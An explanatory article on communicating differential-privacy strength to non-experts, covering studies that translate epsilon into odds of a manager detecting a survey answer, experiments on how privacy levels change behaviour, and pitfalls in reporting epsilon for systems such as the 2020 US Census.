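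In *Centering Policy and Practice*, Cummings and Sarathy (2023) set out what research on usable differential privacy still lacks. They want separate explanations for each group involved, such as patients, engineers, lawyers and executives, covering all the important choices in a system, not only epsilon. They also call for audits and for ways to help people understand the technical details that organisations publish.

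Cummings and Sarathy's most basic request is that researchers find out which risks people care about before offering differential privacy as the answer. Differential privacy does not stop anyone from using general patterns to draw conclusions about a person. They give the example of using census statistics to guess someone's race from their surname. Many specialists would not count this as a breach of privacy, but others would.

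The label's row on graphs has the same difficulty. Suppose the charity publishes a chart showing that most people in a certain job develop a lung disease. The row would still read "blocked", even though a neighbour could guess from the chart that a patient with that job has the disease, whether or not the patient shared any records.

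## Explaining epsilon, the strength of the protection

The privacy label assumes that epsilon is small. To explain the strength of the protection, Cummings and her co-authors turned epsilon into odds. For *What Are the Chances?*, Nanayakkara and colleagues asked 963 US residents on Prolific to imagine that their company was surveying a team about its manager. The survey's only question was whether team members felt adequately supported, and the respondent wanted to answer NO. A manager who suspected this might retaliate with a bad review, extra work or an attempt to fire them.

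The company uses the central model and sends the manager only a noisy count of the NO answers. In one version of the story, the employee can skip the survey, and in the other, everyone must answer but the employee can lie and say YES. The researchers never used the words "differential privacy", so that respondents would not look it up.

### From epsilon to odds

The story describes a worst case, in which the manager knows that everyone else will answer YES. The true number of NOs is therefore 1 if the employee answers honestly and 0 if the employee abstains or lies. Before seeing the report, the manager thinks the two totals are equally likely.

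The company adds Laplace noise with scale 1/ε, a random number t with probability density (ε/2)·e^(−ε|t|). The reported number can be negative or fractional, and its distribution is centred on either 0 or 1. The manager's best guess is NO when the report is above the midpoint, 1/2.

If the employee abstains, the report exceeds 1/2 only when the noise does. The probability of that is the area under the density to the right of 1/2, which is ½·e^(−ε/2). Out of 100 possible reports, the number pointing to NO is therefore

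x = 50·e^(−ε/2)

If the employee takes part, the report points to NO unless the noise is below −1/2. The noise density is symmetric, so the noise is below −1/2 in x reports out of 100, and the other y = 100 − x point to NO.

| ε | Reports in 100 pointing to NO if the employee abstains (x) | Reports in 100 pointing to NO if the employee takes part (y) | The surest the manager can become |
|---|---|---|---|
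| 0.1 | 48 | 52 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 39 | 61 | 62% |
| 2 | 18 | 82 | 88% |
| 4 | 7 | 93 | 98% |

Respondents did not see the last column, so they learned how often the manager would guess NO but not how confident the manager would be. By Bayes' rule, a report of 1 or more multiplies the manager's odds by e^ε, the most that any report can. At ε = 4, such a report raises the manager's confidence from 50% to about 98%, and half of all reports do this when the employee takes part. At ε = 0.5, 61 reports in 100 lead the manager to guess NO, but none makes the manager more than 62% sure.

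This matters if the manager would retaliate only when nearly certain, say 90% sure. At ε = 2 or below, no report would make the manager that sure. At ε = 4, about 80 reports in 100 would if the employee takes part, compared with 2 in 100 if the employee abstains.

The odds also depend on what the manager believed beforehand. If the manager starts with a probability P that the employee said NO, the cutoff moves from 1/2 to 1/2 + ln((1 − P)/P)/(2ε). At ε = 2, a manager who starts at 30% would guess NO after 12 reports in 100 if the employee abstains and 72 in 100 if they take part. At ε = 0.5, no report could make that manager think NO is the more likely answer.

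A medical charity could use the same formula for a published count, replacing the manager with a neighbour who knows every other patient's record. But the formula covers only one count. If ten charts each counted the patient, with fresh noise at ε = 0.5 in each, a neighbour who combined them would guess right about three times in four, compared with 61 times in 100 from one chart.

### Three formats and two controls

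Each respondent saw one explanation, for one of the four values of epsilon:

- **Odds in text** gave x and y as two sentences about 100 potential reports.
- **Odds with icons** added a picture of 100 small reports for each choice, with those pointing to NO coloured in.
- **Sample reports** listed five numbers the manager might receive if the employee took part and five if not, with a note that the numbers could be fractional or negative.

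One control group read that the company would run the survey, with no mention of privacy protection. Another read a description adapted from Xiong and colleagues, which did not include epsilon. Everyone first had to pass the same easy check on the story as in the label survey.

Two true-or-false questions measured objective comprehension. Respondents judged whether the manager was more likely to think they had said NO if they really had than if they hadn't, and whether this was more than twice as likely. The first statement is true at all four values of ε, while the second is true at 2 and 4 but not at 0.1 or 0.5. At 0.5, for example, 61 is only about one and a half times 39. People who read the Xiong text skipped both questions because they had no way to work out the answers.

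### What people understood and what they decided

The sharing ratios in this table are midpoints worked out from the published 95% confidence intervals.

| Format | Comprehension, against no protection | Comprehension, against sample reports | Sharing, against the Xiong text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds in text | No significant difference | 4.68 (3.35–6.54) | 2.5 (1.41–4.30) |
| Odds with icons | 2.36 (1.38–4.05) | 7.56 (5.30–10.77) | 1.9 (1.12–3.37) |
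| Sample reports | 0.32 (0.19–0.54) | – | 3.7 (2.14–6.57) |

Both odds formats were far easier to understand than the sample reports. Nanayakkara and colleagues did not compare text and icons directly, and the intervals overlap, so it is unclear whether icons work better than text. Only the icons did better than the control story, in which there is no protection and the manager learns the answer. That is a surprisingly good result for a format that involves probabilities, but the control group had no numbers to compare and may have found the question about "twice as likely" odd.

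The odds formats had an advantage because readers could answer both questions by comparing two numbers they were shown. The sample reports also contained too little information. At ε = 0.5, the noise has a standard deviation of about 2.8, while the employee's answer changes the count by 1. With five random reports for each choice, abstaining has the higher average more than a quarter of the time. Everyone with the same epsilon saw the same ten numbers, so an unlucky draw would have misled the whole group.

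No format made people feel they understood the protection better than the Xiong text did. But readers of the odds were more likely to feel they had enough information to decide (odds ratios of 1.76 for text and 1.66 for icons). One person who saw sample reports asked for the information that readers of the odds had received, "the chances that my [manager] gets a higher number".

The sample reports nevertheless persuaded the most people to share. The odds of sharing were 0.65 times as high with the text, and 0.51 times as high with the icons, as with the sample reports. As with the vague descriptions, some of the extra consent probably came from people who had misjudged the risk. Nanayakkara and colleagues suggest that the difference is related to how able people felt to decide. People may also have taken a list of scattered numbers as a sign of strong protection, an impression that is nearly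 right at ε = 0.1 but badly wrong at ε = 4.

The published ratios also imply that the Xiong text did not increase sharing. Its readers' odds of sharing were about 0.8 times those of people whose story had no protection. This fits the earlier finding that general descriptions of differential privacy rarely change decisions.

People were less willing to share their data when the protection was weaker. Each increase of 1 in epsilon multiplied the odds of sharing by 0.81 (interval 0.74–0.89), so the odds at ε = 4 were about 44% of those at ε = 0.1. If 70% would share at the strongest setting, about 51% would at the weakest. Informed consent should work this way, and some respondents did weigh the risk like this. One decided to take part because the chance of discovery was "only slightly higher if I participate than if I don't". The estimate pools all three formats, so it doesn't show whether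 people who saw the sample reports also reacted to epsilon.

Some people had other reasons for their decisions. Respondents were more willing to answer truthfully in the compulsory survey than to take part in the optional one, and many said they did not want to lie. Others wanted to know whether their answer would still count after the company added noise. The team suggests giving those odds too, such as the chance that enough NOs remain after the noise is added to send the manager on a training course. The team's later study, *Having Confidence in My Confidence Intervals* (2025), examines how data users work with noisy, privacy-protected data from Wikipedia.

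### Compared with what?

A probability of harm is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. *Am I Private and If So, how Many?* (Franzen, Nuñez von Voigt and colleagues, 2022) tested another way to express epsilon in numbers. Its 343 participants considered sharing travel data from a transport app, and the researchers stated the risk in formats borrowed from medicine, such as "52%" or "26 out of 50". People understood these formats about as well as the usual descriptions without numbers, but felt less confident that they had understood. People who were bad with numbers overestimated how well they understood several of the numerical formats, and the usual description too.

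An attacker who guesses blindly between two possibilities is right 50% of the time, so a risk of 52% is close to the best protection possible, even though it sounds alarming.

According to Nanayakkara and colleagues, Franzen's team compared the risk from sharing with the risk if nobody collected any data. An employee cannot choose the second option, because the survey will go ahead anyway. The workplace study compares taking part with abstaining while everyone else's choice stays the same. The definition of differential privacy makes the same comparison. It is the better baseline for consent, provided the explanation does not suggest that abstaining removes every risk. Even at ε = 4, 7 reports in 100 would point to an employee who had stayed out.

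### Do people respond when the stakes are real?

Before the workplace study, which used imaginary employees, Cummings helped to test reactions to epsilon with real money and a real audience. *The Privacy Elasticity of Behavior* (Dekel, Cummings and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment at Cornell University in 2019. In each session, eight people in one room played seven rounds of a game. In each round, every player divided $10 between a private account and a group account. Each dollar in the group account returned 30 cents to the giver and paid 30 or 50 cents to each of the seven others, so giving more was the generous choice.

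At the end, the experimenters picked one round and announced each player's contribution while that player stood facing the group. The announcement could be false, because with probability p a computer replaced the true contribution with a random whole number from 0 to 10. This is a form of randomised response, with ε = ln((11 − 10p)/p). The experimenters varied p between rounds, from 1 (complete privacy) to 0 (none).

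| ε | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 5.3 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of the $10 given | 30.9% | 32.1% | 37.0% | 36.8% | 41.3% | 44.5% | 46.9% |

The 328 players gave more as their privacy shrank, presumably to avoid looking selfish. The researchers put the privacy elasticity at 0.07 (standard error 0.01), meaning that a 1% increase in e^ε raised contributions by 0.07%. Each increase of 1 in epsilon therefore raised them by about 7%. The effect was about the same in the first round (0.06, standard error 0.03), before players knew that the level of privacy would change, so they were not just reacting to the contrast between rounds.

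These players understood the protection unusually well. They had practised with a virtual roulette wheel and an 11-sided die, and answered 85% of the comprehension questions correctly at the first attempt. The experiment supports the idea that people adjust to intermediate values of epsilon once they understand them. It is weaker evidence about consent, because nobody could refuse to take part in the announcements. The players changed their behaviour instead, as patients might change what they tell a doctor.

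Outside the laboratory, most people do not know how strong their protection is, which gives companies little reason to strengthen it. *Privacy Elasticity* (Dekel, Cummings and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a firm that asks owners to test their devices for a defect. More noise may persuade more owners to take part, but it makes each answer less informative. With the coin-flip procedure at ε = ln 3, the firm would need at least four times as many participants to match the accuracy it would get without noise. A firm that cares only about accuracy will therefore offer privacy only if doing so greatly increases participation. Where it doesn't, the authors suggest that regulation may be necessary.

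### Reporting epsilon for real systems

Nobody can work out such odds for a real system unless its operator publishes the settings. Cummings, Desfontaines and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Differential Privacy*, argue that users learn nothing meaningful from a claim of differential privacy that leaves out epsilon. They add that many large systems have used epsilon values that give little real protection.

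Cynthia Dwork, Nitin Kohli and Deirdre Mulligan proposed a public registry that would make these values easy to find. Cummings and Sarathy list its aims as helping organisations learn from each other, allowing oversight, and putting pressure on those engaged in privacy theater. Nanayakkara and colleagues think their odds could make such a registry understandable to the public.

Epsilon is less reliable as a common scale than it seems. One expert interviewed for *We Need a Standard* called it "a Rosetta Stone across a whole bunch of different kinds of differential privacy", but another warned that relying on it can make the combined guarantee for several analyses look weaker than it is.

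For the 2020 US Census, the Census Bureau announced ε = 19.61 for the data used to draw electoral districts. Taken literally, this allows one record to multiply a probability by about 330 million. Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*, traced the number to adding 17.14 for data on people and 2.47 for data on housing. Converting the combined guarantee in one step gives 17.44 instead. Both 19.61 and 17.44 come from translating a different kind of guarantee into an epsilon with a tiny delta, which discards most of the original guarantee.

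Terada and colleagues instead ask how well an observer could tell apart two versions of the data that differ in one record. An observer who accepts a 1% rate of false alarms would detect the change at most 70% of the time. An ordinary guarantee with ε = 4.25 and no delta would set the same limit. At false-alarm rates of 5% and 10%, the equivalent values of ε are 2.94 and 3.18. The census protection was much stronger than ε = 19.61 suggests, but still not strong, because an observer who accepts a 5% rate of false alarms could detect the change up to 95% of the time. The calculation leaves out the figures that the bureau published without noise, such as state populations.

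Ranking two systems by epsilon can even put them in the wrong order. Suppose the company in the workplace survey uses either Laplace noise with ε = 1 or Gaussian noise, which follows the ordinary bell curve, with the same variance. Gaussian noise has a finite epsilon only if delta is above zero, and at a delta of one in ten billion its epsilon is 4.49, so its protection looks far weaker. The table, based on calculations by Terada and colleagues, shows how often a manager could detect a NO.

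| Chance of wrongly accusing an employee who abstained | Chance of detecting a NO, Laplace noise | Chance of detecting a NO, Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 5.3% |
| 5% | 13.6% | 17.4% |
| 10% | 27.2% | 28.3% |
| 25% | 63.2% | 51.3% |
| 50% | 81.6% | 76.0% |

Gaussian noise protects the employee less well from a cautious manager, but better from one who does not mind accusing innocent people. In 2026, Gomez and colleagues proposed that organisations instead report μ, a number from a version of the definition called Gaussian differential privacy. It is the distance, in standard deviations, between two bell curves that are as easy to tell apart as the two sets of possible results. Terada and colleagues point out that this reverses the error. Gaussian noise now looks stronger (0.71 against 1.03), although it is weaker against the cautious manager.

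The odds that Nanayakkara and colleagues designed avoid this problem if the company calculates them from the noise it actually adds. With the cutoff at 1/2, the employee would read 30 and 70 for Laplace noise, and 36 and 64 for Gaussian noise. Someone who found only "ε = 4.49" in a registry and put it into the Laplace formula would tell the employee 5 and 95. A registry therefore needs to record the type and amount of noise, along with epsilon and delta.
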